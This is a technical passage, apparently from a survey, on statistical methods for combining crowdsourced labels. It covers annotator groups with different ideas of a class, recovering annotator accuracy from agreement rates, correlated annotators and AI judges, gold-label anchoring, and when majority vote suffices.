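Welinder and colleagues designed two further experiments to test whether the model could detect that annotators were looking at different things. In the first, annotators sorted 200 greebles, like the figures in the GLAD experiments, into two classes. The classes differed in both height and colour, but the researchers told some annotators to go by height and others to go by colour. Each image had 20 labels.

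The model's input did not include which instruction each annotator had received, but its estimated decision boundaries formed two clusters, one for each instruction. The model also estimated reversed directions for a few annotators who had mixed up the classes because the colour instructions were ambiguous.

In this experiment, combining the groups is better than choosing between them. Height and colour each separate the classes imperfectly, so someone who judged by only one of them would be right 89% of the time, even without any noise. Someone who used both equally would be right 96% of the time.

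The second experiment gave everyone the same question, whether a photograph showed a duck. The 240 photographs consisted of 50 each of mallards, American black ducks, Canada geese and red-necked grebes, and 40 in which no bird was clearly visible. Forty Mechanical Turk workers labelled each photograph. The estimated boundaries fell roughly into three clusters, which correspond to different ideas of what a duck is. The last column shows how many photographs an annotator would get right by applying each idea perfectly:

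| What the group calls a duck | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Ducks only | 240 (100%) |
| Ducks and grebes | 190 (79.2%) |
| Ducks, grebes and geese | 140 (58.3%) |

Annotators in the first group were better at excluding geese than grebes, perhaps because Canada geese have distinctive long, black necks. A few annotators did not fit into any of the groups.

Welinder's model labelled 75.4% of the photographs correctly, compared with 68.3% for majority vote and 60.4% for GLAD. A person who mistook every grebe for a duck but made no other errors would have done better than all three. GLAD's accuracy is close to that of calling every bird a duck. Other combinations of errors could produce the same figure, but GLAD may well have given the most weight to annotators with the broadest idea of a duck, whose answers could be very consistent because they only had to notice whether there was a bird.

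*OpinionRank* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) later reached 86.7% on the waterbird labels without any hidden positions. The method counts how often each pair of annotators agrees and treats each agreement as a recommendation. It then ranks the annotators much as Google's PageRank ranks web pages, giving more weight to recommendations from annotators whom others recommend. A more detailed model of the annotators therefore does not necessarily give better labels.

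### What the labels cannot settle

The labels depend on positions and directions only through the dot product w_j · x_i. Applying the same rotation to all the positions and directions leaves this product unchanged, so the labels cannot determine the axes. The priors remove some of this freedom by fixing the centres of the two classes. In two dimensions, the axes can then only swap places, but in three, everything can still rotate around the line that joins the two centres.

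In the greeble experiment, the two axes roughly matched colour and height. However, Welinder and colleagues had generated the heights and colours from the same distribution that the model assumes for hidden positions, with centres at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and standard deviations of 0.8. With ordinary photographs, there is no reason to expect an axis to match anything as simple as height. The clusters of annotators are easier to interpret than the axes, because one can look at which photographs each cluster accepts.

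As in GLAD, only a prior determines which class is which. The prior here is even weaker, giving each weight a 37% chance of being negative, but over many annotators it amounts to assuming that they are right more often than wrong. A bias shared by all annotators also can't be detected from the labels, because raising every threshold has the same effect as moving every item away from class 1. Choosing between these explanations depends on assuming that thresholds average about zero and that the two classes are equally common.

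Each extra dimension adds one number per annotator and one per item. The waterbird model has two coordinates for each photograph, and only the labels on that photograph can directly determine them. Forty labels per photograph are enough to estimate the coordinates, but five yes-or-no labels would give little information about them. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* observes that no realistic project would collect even 39 labels per item.

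Even unlimited labels from the same people would not show that the first idea of a duck is the correct one, although they would make all three ideas perfectly clear. The zoological fact that grebes are not ducks has to come from outside the data. A few gold labels on grebes and geese would be enough to identify the group that uses the word correctly, but they have to be on birds the groups disagree about, which rules out mallards.

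### Choosing between groups

Without gold labels, a method needs an assumption about which group to believe. *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought* (Tian and Zhu, 2012) assumes that reliable annotators usually belong to large groups. Tian and Zhu asked 402 Mechanical Turk workers to count objects in pictures, among other tasks. One picture contained 65 small drawings of people. Most workers counted about 65, but a few answered 0, presumably because they did not consider drawings to be people.

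Tian and Zhu used Welinder's model to estimate each worker's reliability, then averaged the answers of the ten most reliable. Most random starting points gave the correct answer of 65. With a bad starting point, the model rated the small group as reliable, and the answer was 0. The bad starting point also lowered the estimated number of apples in another picture from 26 to 24, when the true number was 27. Tian and Zhu also question whether very different tasks can share one hidden space and whether linear boundaries and normal distributions describe real annotators.

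Their own method does not need a starting point. For each task, it calculates how probable it is that any two workers belong to the same group, based on how similar their answers are. Adding these probabilities gives the expected size of each worker's group. The method then approximates all the group sizes by a product:

expected group size = worker's reliability × task's clarity

A worker with a reliability of 5 would thus share a group with about 300 people on a task with a clarity of 60. The ten workers with the highest reliability gave average counts of 65, 5, 8 and 26 for the four pictures; the true counts were 65, 5, 8 and 27.

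Tian and Zhu acknowledge that their assumption fails when a task misleads most people into the same wrong answer. *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case in which 74 people gave the most popular answer to a question and only 3 gave the right one.

Xu and colleagues instead trust the group that is most certain. Their model extends hidden positions to more than two classes. Each annotator has an idea of what each class looks like, which is also a point in the hidden space, and the more closely an item matches that idea, the more likely the annotator is to choose that class. Within a group, the annotators' ideas of the different classes relate to one another in the same way, which keeps the number of parameters down. The fitted model sorts the items into clusters without labelling them, so for each cluster Xu and colleagues find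 the group whose idea of some class matches it most strongly and use that group's label.

This rule can favour a small group of experts over many people who are guessing. On Bluebirds, the method classified 93.5% of the photographs correctly. But certainty is only useful if it comes from knowledge, and people who think that every waterbird is a duck may be more certain about a goose than people trying to recall how geese differ from ducks.

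### Later models of groups and skills

Grouping annotators can be useful even if nobody wants to choose between the groups, because annotators who behave alike can share parameters. *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (2018) tested a model that sorts annotators into clusters. On Bluebirds it always beat majority vote, but it needed at least ten clusters to beat Dawid–Skene. With 39 annotators, that is about four per cluster, so a few broad types were not enough to describe them. On the sentence pairs that Raykar and colleagues also used, two clusters were enough to beat both methods. Tian Tian and Jun Zhu's *Uncovering the Latent Structures of Crowd Labeling* also divides the items, assuming that they belong to several hidden classes.

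Welinder's thesis, *Hybrid Human-Machine Vision Systems* (2012), extends the signal detection model from yes-or-no answers to confidence ratings by giving each annotator several thresholds instead of one. In an experiment, annotators rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that a grid of dots contained a brighter dot, the sign of "radioactivity". Some used all five ratings about equally often, while others hardly used the middle of the scale. A rating of 5 from someone who often gives extreme ratings is therefore weaker evidence than the same rating from someone who rarely does. Annotators used the scale more consistently after training with rewards and penalties. The thesis also describes a method in which annotators group similar images and the model estimates which features each person used.

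*Joint Multi-Dimensional Model for Global and Time-Series Annotations* (2020) deals with annotators who rate each item on several related scales, such as different aspects of emotion. An annotator who misunderstands one scale may let it affect their ratings on another. The model gives each annotator a matrix describing how the true values on all the scales combine in that person's ratings. The dimensions are the named scales on the questionnaire, so they are easier to interpret than Welinder's hidden axes.

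More recent methods often model each annotator's views separately instead of first estimating one true label. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) trains a model to predict each annotator's own answer, and takes the majority of these predictions only when a single label is needed. This is useful when groups of annotators differ in their values rather than their knowledge.

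Researchers can also start from known groups. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) compared how experts, novices and crowd workers rated the quality of arguments in two data sets. Combining groups always gave lower agreement than the most consistent of them had on its own. This is evidence of real differences between the groups, because their membership did not depend on the ratings. If an algorithm had grouped people by similar ratings, higher agreement within the groups would have followed automatically.

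## When reliability can be recovered without answers

EM can recover the accuracies of A, B and C without an answer key, so the labels must contain enough information to determine them. In the simplest case, a short formula gives the accuracies from how often each pair of annotators agrees. Suppose there are two classes, each annotator has the same accuracy p_j on both, and the errors are independent. Define annotator j's *margin* as the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong:

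m_j = p_j − (1 − p_j) = 2p_j − 1

The margin is 1 for a perfect annotator, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate of j and k = p_j p_k + (1 − p_j)(1 − p_k) = (1 + m_j m_k)/2

Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of the two margins. Three annotators give three such products, from which we can find each margin:

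m_1² = (m_1 m_2)(m_1 m_3) / (m_2 m_3)

For example, suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products of their margins are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. So m_1² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which makes m_1 0.8 and means annotator 1 is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives margins of 0.6 and 0.4 for annotators 2 and 3, so they are right 80% and 70% of the time.

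Two annotators are not enough to determine accuracy, because an agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 but also 1.0 and 0.74. Adding a third annotator who guesses doesn't help, because a guesser agrees with each of the others 50% of the time, however accurate they are. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, therefore require at least three annotators who are not guessing. Their method applies the formula to each annotator in turn, using the two others whose agreement rate is furthest from 50%. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) instead divides the other annotators into pairs, applies the formula with each pair and combines the results into a confidence interval.

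### Two coins and three annotators

The two-coin model has more unknowns because each annotator has both a sensitivity and a specificity. Two annotators can give four combinations of answers to a yes-or-no question. The frequencies of these combinations add up to 1, so only three are independent, but there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the class frequency q. Three annotators can give eight combinations, so there are seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. A fourth annotator adds eight independent frequencies and only two unknowns.

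Having as many numbers as unknowns does not guarantee a solution, but in this case there is one. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which uses three AI judges to estimate how often an AI agent succeeds, gives the equations. Write J_j = s_j + t_j − 1, which is zero for a spammer. The *covariance* of two annotators' answers measures how much more often both answer 1 than they would if their answers were unrelated. It equals

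covariance of j and k = q(1 − q) × J_j × J_k

The three covariances cannot determine the J's, because q is also unknown. The missing number comes from a three-way version of the covariance, the average product of all three annotators' deviations from their own average answers:

T = q(1 − q)(1 − 2q) × J_1 × J_2 × J_3

If we square T and divide by the product of the three covariances, the J's cancel and leave (1 − 2q)²/(q(1 − q)). A ratio of 2.25, for instance, means that q is either 20% or 80%. Once we choose between these values, we can calculate each J_j from the covariances. We can then use the share of items that an annotator labels 1 to calculate their sensitivity and specificity from J_j. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, extend this approach to any number of classifiers and prove that the estimates approach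 the true values as the number of items grows, provided that the errors are independent.

Three-way statistics are harder to estimate with more classes, because with ten classes, three annotators can give a thousand combinations of labels. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) uses only pairs of annotators, but assumes that for every class, some annotator almost never uses that label wrongly. If one person says "mallard" only for mallards, the other annotators' answers on the photographs this person labels "mallard" show how they label true mallards. Nobody needs to know in advance who this person is, because the algorithm looks for the purest patterns of answers, of which all the others are mixtures. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest giving every pair of annotators some items in common, so that everyone overlaps with the reliable ones.

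Models that include item difficulty, such as GLAD, had no comparable guarantees when *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) reviewed these results.

### The mirror solution

The formula for m_1² does not determine the sign of m_1. Agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% are as consistent with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 as with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. As with GLAD, reversing every annotator and every true label leaves the fit unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish the two solutions. The two-coin model has the same ambiguity between q = 20% and q = 80%.

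Methods must therefore assume that annotators are mostly better than chance, but they differ in how much they assume. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026), on combining outlines that several people have drawn on medical images, assumes that every annotator is better than chance. Bonald and Combes assume only that the sum of the margins is positive, so a few annotators can be adversarial if the others outweigh them. The one-accuracy method of Zhang and colleagues applies the agreement formula, then switches to the mirror image if the average estimated accuracy is below chance.

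Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, offer another justification, which is that if the truth is defined as whatever most of the crowd would answer, the average worker is better than chance by definition. With that definition, however, the method estimates only the majority opinion.

### How many labels it takes

The agreement formula gives exact results only if the agreement rates are exact. B and C agree on 52% of items, so the product of their margins is 0.04. Estimating A's accuracy requires dividing by this product, but with 100 items the estimate of the product has a standard error of 0.10 and can easily come out negative. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 10,000 items.

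Bonald and Combes proved that no method can avoid this problem in the worst case. The number of items needed depends on the most informative pair available for the annotator who is hardest to assess, and it grows with the inverse square of the product of that pair's margins. For A, B and C the product is 0.04, while for annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 it is 0.24, so A, B and C need about 36 times as many items. If each annotator labels only a random tenth of the items, any two share just 1% of them, and the number needed rises another hundredfold.

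Karger and colleagues asked how many labels each item needs. They imagine a large crowd in which each worker labels one batch of items and never returns. The crowd's quality Q is the average of m_j². In their simplest example, a share Q of the workers is always right and everyone else guesses. Even someone who knew exactly who was guessing would still have to guess the answer to an item that only guessers had labelled. With L labels per item, this happens with probability (1 − Q)^L, and half of those guesses are wrong, so the error rate is at least (1 − Q)^L / 2. If Q is 10%, an error rate of 1% takes at least 38 labels per item. Majority vote needs about 540, because the average label is right only 55% of the time. If Q falls to 5%, the minimum roughly doubles to 77, but the number needed for majority vote quadruples to about 2,160.

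Karger and colleagues proved that their algorithm can reach an error rate ε with a number of labels per item proportional to (1/Q) × log(1/ε), where Q is the quality of the crowd. They also proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor for the worst crowd of a given quality. Majority vote can need a number proportional to 1/Q². Like EM, the algorithm alternates between weighting answers by trust in each worker and updating that trust. However, the constant in the guarantee is so large that, with Q at 10% and a target error of 1%, it requires about 1,700 labels per item, more than majority vote needs. The algorithm did much better in simulations, where it began to beat majority vote at five labels per item when Q was 30%.

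A method can learn whom to trust only if each worker labels enough items. If each worker labels R items, the condition for beating majority vote is

(L − 1)(R − 1) × Q² > 1

With Q at 10% and five labels per item, each worker has to label more than 26 items to pass the threshold. Below the threshold, Karger and colleagues found that neither their algorithm nor EM improved on majority vote. They hired 28 workers on Mechanical Turk to compare colours and estimated Q at about 17.5%. The formula predicted an advantage over majority vote from about five labels per item, but the advantage appeared at about eight.

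The theorem assumes that all items are equally hard and that the project assigns them to workers at random in equal batches. When Zhang and colleagues ran the algorithm on the sentence pairs from Mechanical Turk, it got 39.8% of them wrong, compared with 10.3% for majority vote and 7.1% for Dawid–Skene. They suggest this is because real data violate the algorithm's idealised assumptions. The workloads in this data set were unequal, since Raykar and colleagues mention that one of the 164 workers labelled all 800 pairs.

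Zhang and colleagues calculate a starting point for EM in the full Dawid–Skene model by dividing the annotators into three groups. They treat each group's average answer as one annotator's and use three-way statistics to estimate the groups' confusion matrices. They then estimate each annotator's own matrix by comparing that annotator with another group. With enough annotators and items, one round of EM from this starting point is guaranteed to label every item correctly with high probability. The guarantee requires that every class occurs and that the groups' answers distinguish all the classes. Each group must also choose the right label more often, on average, than any particular wrong one, although individual annotators can be worse than chance.

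The proof often requires an impractical number of items. That number grows with the inverse thirteenth power of a measure of how informative the groups' answers are, so halving the measure multiplies the number by 8,192. For the one-accuracy model, halving the third-best annotator's distance from guessing multiplies the requirement by 64. Zhang and colleagues say that these conditions might be improvable, and their experiments worked with much less data.

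### Annotators who copy each other

These guarantees all assume independent errors. Suppose annotator 1 is right 90% of the time and annotators 2 and 3 are each right 80% of the time, but 2 and 3 always copy each other. Annotator 1 agrees with each of them on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of items, and they agree with each other on 100%. The apparent products of margins are 0.48, 0.48 and 1. The formula gives

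m_1² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 1, so m_1 = 0.48 and the accuracy is 0.74

m_2² = 0.48 × 1 / 0.48 = 1, so the accuracy is 1

Annotator 3 gets the same result as annotator 2. The formula rates the copiers as perfect and the real expert at 74%. A weighted vote based on these estimates always follows the copiers, so it is right 80% of the time, while following the expert would be right 90%. The weighted vote also assigns complete certainty to every answer.

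More items would not correct the mistake. If the classes are equally common, the labels have exactly the same distribution as those of two perfect annotators and an independent third who is right 74% of the time. The model therefore fits perfectly, and EM cannot find a solution with a higher likelihood. The models estimate higher accuracy for annotators who agree, but agreement is evidence of accuracy only when errors are independent. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) observes that Dawid–Skene recovers a hidden class that accounts for the annotators' agreement, and that equating this class with the truth is an assumption that cannot be tested from their answers. In this example, the hidden class is the copiers' shared answer.

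Annotators rarely copy each other outright, but they can share mistakes for many reasons, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured such dependence among AI judges. A fourth annotator makes it possible to detect the problem. If all errors are independent, then

(m_1 m_2)(m_3 m_4) = (m_1 m_4)(m_2 m_3)

because both sides contain the same four margins. Suppose annotator 4 works independently and is right 70% of the time. The left side comes out as 0.48 × 0.24 = 0.12 and the right side as 0.32 × 1 = 0.32, so some pair on the right must agree too often. However, the equation doesn't show which pair. Annotators 2 and 3 may be copying each other, or they may be perfect while 1 and 4 share mistakes.

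*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) turns this check into a method. For every pair of classifiers, it adds up the mismatches over all sets of four that include the pair, then groups together classifiers whose pairs have high totals. The model assumes that each group follows a hidden "teacher" and that the teachers err independently. The method estimates each teacher's answers from its group, then combines the teachers as if they were ordinary annotators, so two copiers in the same group would count as one source.

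They tested it on three data sets from a competition to detect cancer mutations in DNA, each with over 100,000 items and around a hundred classifiers. The table shows the average of the error rates on the two classes:

| Method | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Weighted vote, estimated accuracies | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Weighted vote, true accuracies | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
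| Grouped classifiers | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Best single classifier | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

Both weighted votes assume independence, and knowing the true accuracies made no difference. The remaining errors therefore came from counting dependent votes as separate evidence, not from misjudging the classifiers. On the second set, the best single classifier beat every combination, but identifying it would require true labels.

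*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that dependence between judges can also carry information about the true label. Its model gives each pair of judges a *coupling*, which measures their tendency to vote together beyond what their separate tendencies explain. If the couplings are the same for both true labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with corrected weights. If the couplings differ, the best rule also uses pairs of votes. In an extreme example, every judge answers 1 half the time whatever the true label is, but most judges take the same side when the label is 1 and split evenly when it is 0. A method that assumes independence gets no information from these votes, while a rule based only on how lopsided the vote is becomes almost perfect as judges are added. In another example,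 each judge is better than chance, yet methods that assume independence still get a fixed share of the labels wrong however many judges there are.

These models need more data, since six judges have 15 couplings for each true label. They also can't resolve the ambiguity in the four-annotator example. *Multi-Agent Screening* notes that models with several shared influences need a further assumption about which influence is the quality one wants to measure.

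### Gold labels as anchors

A few gold labels are usually enough to rule out the mirror solution. If the estimated labels are 90% accurate in one solution, they are 10% accurate in its mirror image. Each gold label that matches the estimate multiplies the odds in favour of the first solution by 9, so three matches make it 729 times as probable as the mirror image. If the estimated labels are only 60% accurate, each match multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each mismatch divides them by 1.5, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 typically takes almost 60 gold labels. With more than two classes, the gold labels also have to cover the different classes, because the names of any of them could have been swapped.

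Gold labels can expose copiers too. Annotators 2 and 3 are estimated to be perfect but are wrong on one item in five, so there is an 89% chance that ten gold items include at least one they got wrong. Adding the gold items to the data and refitting the model is not enough, however. If the copiers get two of the ten wrong and there are 10,000 other items, the best fit still puts their accuracy at about 99.98%, because their agreement on the 10,000 items outweighs the two known errors. It is better to keep the gold items separate and use them to check or correct the estimates.

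*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* tests such a correction in a simulation where the judges share mistakes. As the judges' errors became more dependent, the average error of the estimates without human labels rose from 0.0085 to 0.0343. Correcting the estimates with human labels for a random 10% of the items kept the error between 0.006 and 0.010. Without such labels, one can only report a range that allows for some amount of dependence, and the right amount can't be determined from the three judges' answers. In one example, the estimate was 0.502 and the true value 0.525, and the range that allowed for the actual dependence ran from 0.413 to 0.597.

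Gold labels matter most when there are only two annotators. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* used two AI models to sort 35,278 code comments that appear to mention AI assistance into six types of task, plus a "false positive" class for comments that weren't really about AI. The models disagreed about the task on a third of all comments. With seven classes, their answers provide only 48 numbers to estimate 90 unknowns, so the estimates depend heavily on the 400 human-labelled comments that EM started from.

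The study kept another 100 human-labelled comments for testing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, EM's labels scored 0.70 against the human labels for the type of task and 0.81 for how AI had contributed. The two human annotators had scored 0.76 and 0.66 against each other before resolving their differences, so EM's labels were about as close to the human ones as could be expected.

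But gold labels anchor only the classes they cover. Only 16 of the 500 human-labelled comments were about documentation, so about 13 gold labels determined the starting error rates for that class. The gold set seems to have contained no false positives, because the annotators had removed 173 of them while collecting the sample, yet EM put 7,697 comments in the false-positive class.

The class frequencies are another reason for doubt. Improving existing code accounted for 4% of the human-labelled sample but 15% of the comments that EM kept, while bug fixing accounted for 5% of the sample and 1.4% of the kept comments. These gaps are too large to be sampling error. The study interprets the low figure for bug fixing as a sign that developers don't often ask AI for help with it, but the two models may have mislabelled such comments in ways that the gold labels did not correct. The human-labelled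 sample was random within each programming language, so it is probably the better guide to how common each task is.

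## What the models gain over majority vote, and what extra labels buy

The papers that introduced GLAD, Raykar's model and Welinder's model all reported gains over majority vote, but independent comparisons are a better guide to performance on new data. Sheshadri and Lease tested existing methods on ten public data sets with gold labels. On the seven with yes-or-no questions, Dawid–Skene had the highest average accuracy, three percentage points above majority vote. Raykar's model averaged 80.9%, between the two. The items had no features, so it was in effect Dawid–Skene with priors on the error rates. A model with a single accuracy per annotator averaged 77.2%, two points below majority vote.

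Results differed widely between the data sets behind these averages. In one, workers judged the order of events in a text, with ten labels for each of 462 items. Majority vote was right on 93.9% of them, and no method improved on it. In another, workers judged whether each of 100 Mechanical Turk jobs was spam. Majority vote got only 66.0% right, but no other method did better. Sheshadri and Lease suggest that the data set was too small. Each item had about 23 labels, but each worker had labelled only about 15 items, which are very few from which to estimate a worker's sensitivity and specificity.

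On larger data sets, the gains over majority vote range from nothing to seven points:

| Items | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,315 pairs of products, same or different | 3 | 89.7% | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| 1,000 tweets, positive about a company or not | 20 | 93.3% | 96.0% | 95.2% |
| 5,892 phrases labelled in an online game, 4 classes | 7 | 88% | 94% | – |
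| 20,232 documents, relevance to a topic, 4 classes | 5 | 54.2% | 61.3% | 53.6% |
| 11,040 websites, suitability for children, 4 classes | 8 | 36.0% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

The product pairs show why accuracy alone can understate a gain. Almost nine in ten pairs are different products, so someone who always answers "different" is nearly as accurate as majority vote. One visible difference is enough to tell two products apart, but a worker has to check every feature to be sure they are the same, so the workers' errors lean towards "different". Dawid–Skene can represent this bias and raises the F1 for finding identical products from 59% to 72%. GLAD, which gives each worker a single ability score, reaches only 60%. It also took more than an hour and a half on the relevance judgments, compared with 11 seconds for Dawid–Skene.

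On the websites, every method scored between 35% and 37%, and using more than about five labels per site did not help. The raters may have shared a standard that differed from the one behind the gold labels, in which case no weighting could have corrected for it. For numerical ratings, equal weights can even be more accurate than weighting raters by precision. When ten people rated the emotion in each of 700 short texts from −100 to 100, the plain average had a typical error of 17.8 points, compared with 19.0 for Raykar's weighting by precision without the regression.

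Some users care more about the annotators than about the labels. For the players of the online game, Dawid–Skene's accuracy estimates correlated at 0.88 with accuracy on the gold labels, compared with 0.77 for estimates based on majority vote. A hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene, which usually predicts well, labelled only 89% of the game's phrases correctly. A few good players had supplied most of the labels and many weak players had supplied the rest, so a prior built around one typical player probably fitted neither group. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* tested exam-style models on six data sets. On most of them, annotator abilities and item difficulties estimated without the gold labels correlated strongly with those estimated from the gold labels. The correlation tended to be weaker for models with more parameters.

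Goh and colleagues designed their benchmark to test their own method, CROWDLAB. It uses 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. For the main test, they added annotators, starting with the least accurate, until every photograph had at least one label. This took 511 people, whose average accuracy was 91%. One task was to find the majority labels that were wrong, using each method's confidence scores. The published ratios imply that 87 of the 100 labels with the lowest scores were wrong for GLAD, and 73 or 83 for CROWDLAB, depending on the classifier. When the score was simply the share of annotators who agreed with the label, about 25 were wrong.

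Goh and colleagues still rank CROWDLAB above GLAD because they divide these figures by the overall share of wrong labels. But that share works out to 5.5% for GLAD and about 4% for CROWDLAB, so the two methods do not seem to have scored the same labels, although the paper states that they did. This makes the ranking doubtful. CROWDLAB also did almost as well when every annotator had the same weight, which suggests most of its advantage came from the classifier.

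### When majority vote is good enough

Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out when no other rule can beat majority vote on yes-or-no questions. Suppose all annotators have the same error rate e, below one half, in both classes, their errors are independent, and each item has an odd number of labels. Majority vote is then optimal on every single item if

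e < q < 1 − e

where q is again the proportion of items whose true label is 1. In the closest possible vote, one answer wins by a single label, which multiplies its odds by (1 − e)/e. If everyone is right 80% of the time, this factor is 4, so only classes more unequal than 4 to 1 can overturn the vote. Suppose just 10% of items are a 1. An item with two votes for 1 and one for 0 then has odds of 4 to 9, or a 31% probability of being a 1, and majority vote gives the wrong answer more often than not.

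Majority vote may not be the best rule for equally reliable annotators if they all lean the same way. Suppose five annotators like D each have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, and the two classes are equally common. When three answer 1 and two answer 0, the probability that the true class is 1 is only 8.5%, because annotators who rarely miss a 1 have answered 0 twice. The best rule requires at least four votes for a 1 and is right 94.5% of the time, compared with 84.1% for majority vote.

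The best rule in these calculations uses the true error rates. A fitted model has to estimate them, so it can do worse than majority vote even where the best rule would do better. Purificato and colleagues also give a test that works with estimates. If the estimated error rates and class frequencies are far enough inside the range where majority vote is optimal to allow for their uncertainty, there is no reason to try a more complicated method.

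In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid–Skene was six to seven points more accurate than majority vote with three, five or seven labels per item. Its lead fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points without adversarial annotators, and rose to 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. A simpler rule weighted people by their agreement with the consensus, which was wrong on a fifth of the items. When items had three labels, this rule gave exactly the same answers as majority vote, as in the earlier example with A, B and C.

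According to *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), models with a confusion matrix for each worker are effective when items have about three labels or fewer, or when some workers are adversarial. With many labels per item, independent errors tend to cancel out in a majority vote. The models also need each annotator to label enough items, as Karger and colleagues' threshold requires. The product pairs had only three labels each, but the average worker labelled about 140 of them.

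### Where to spend the next label

Collecting a fixed number of labels per item wastes money on easy items. Suppose every annotator is right 80% of the time, and we keep asking until one answer leads by two, a rule that *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* analyses. The final answer is right with probability 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 94.1%, and an item takes 2/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 2.9 labels on average. A majority of five is right 94.2% of the time, so stopping early gives practically the same accuracy for about 40% less money. But the 94.1% figure depends on knowing the annotators' accuracy. If they are right only 70% of the time, the same rule gives the right answer 84% of the time.

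The same arithmetic shows where another label is most useful. If the votes are tied, one more label from such an annotator raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 80%. If all three labels agree, the answer is already 98.5% likely to be right, and one more label cannot change it. Some items stay in doubt because they are ambiguous, so a project needs a maximum number of labels per item. More labels also won't correct the answer to a misleading item, such as the duck that looks like a goose, and will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

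When training a classifier, labelling a new item may be better than relabelling an old one. If the features predict the label only weakly, n labels are worth roughly n × m² correct ones, where the margin m is the labels' accuracy minus their error rate. At 80% accuracy the margin is 0.6, so 300 labels on 300 different items are worth about 108 correct labels. Three labels on each of 100 items give majority labels that are 89.6% accurate and worth about 63 correct labels. New items are the better choice if they are free, but three labels per item are better once obtaining an item costs more than about 1.7 labels, as it easily does for medical scans. Labelling new items doesn't help when someone needs the right answers for the existing ones, such as a patient's diagnosis or the answer key of a test set.

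Choosing who gives the label can also help. Annotator A is right 90% of the time, and a majority vote needs about 41 people who are each right 60% of the time to match that. A label from A is therefore worth many times the normal price, if A's accuracy is known and A has time.

Welinder and Perona's online method, published in 2010, combines stopping early with choosing annotators. It keeps a list of experts and a list of blocked annotators, both empty at the start, and works through the items in batches:

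1. **Check each item.** Calculate the probability of each possible true label from the labels so far and the current reliability estimates. If the most probable answer passes a chosen threshold, the item is finished.
2. **Ask for another label if necessary.** Offer the item to the experts first. If none of them responds within a set time, offer it to anyone who is not blocked. Then recalculate the probabilities and repeat until the item passes the threshold or reaches the maximum number of labels.
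3. **Re-estimate the annotators.** After the batch, update each annotator's reliability from the probable true labels, with a prior for people who have labelled little.
4. **Update the lists.** If an annotator's estimate is still too uncertain, leave that person off both lists. Otherwise, add them to the experts if they are good enough and block them if they are not.
5. **Start the next batch** with the new lists.

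For example, suppose the threshold is 95%, the classes are equally common, and two experts are each right 90% of the time. One label gives 90% confidence, so the method collects a second. If the second expert agrees, confidence rises to about 99% and the item is finished. If the second expert disagrees, it returns to 50% and the method collects a label from a third person. Requiring a fairly certain estimate before blocking anyone protects newcomers who make an early mistake. But if most annotators make the same mistake in the first batches, the method can promote them and block those who don't make it, and blocked annotators get no further items on which to prove themselves.

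A simpler algorithm tries to predict what the majority of a whole crowd would answer without asking everyone. For each item it does the following:

1. Ask the two annotators with the highest quality scores and one chosen at random. An annotator's score is their rate of agreement with past results, pulled towards 50% while there are few of them.
2. Add up the votes, counting each answer of 1 as plus the annotator's score and each 0 as minus the score.
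3. Look at the best annotator who has not yet answered. If this person's vote could reverse the result or bring it close to a tie, ask them and add their vote. Repeat until the next vote could no longer do so.
4. Take the sign of the sum as the answer, then update the scores of everyone who voted.

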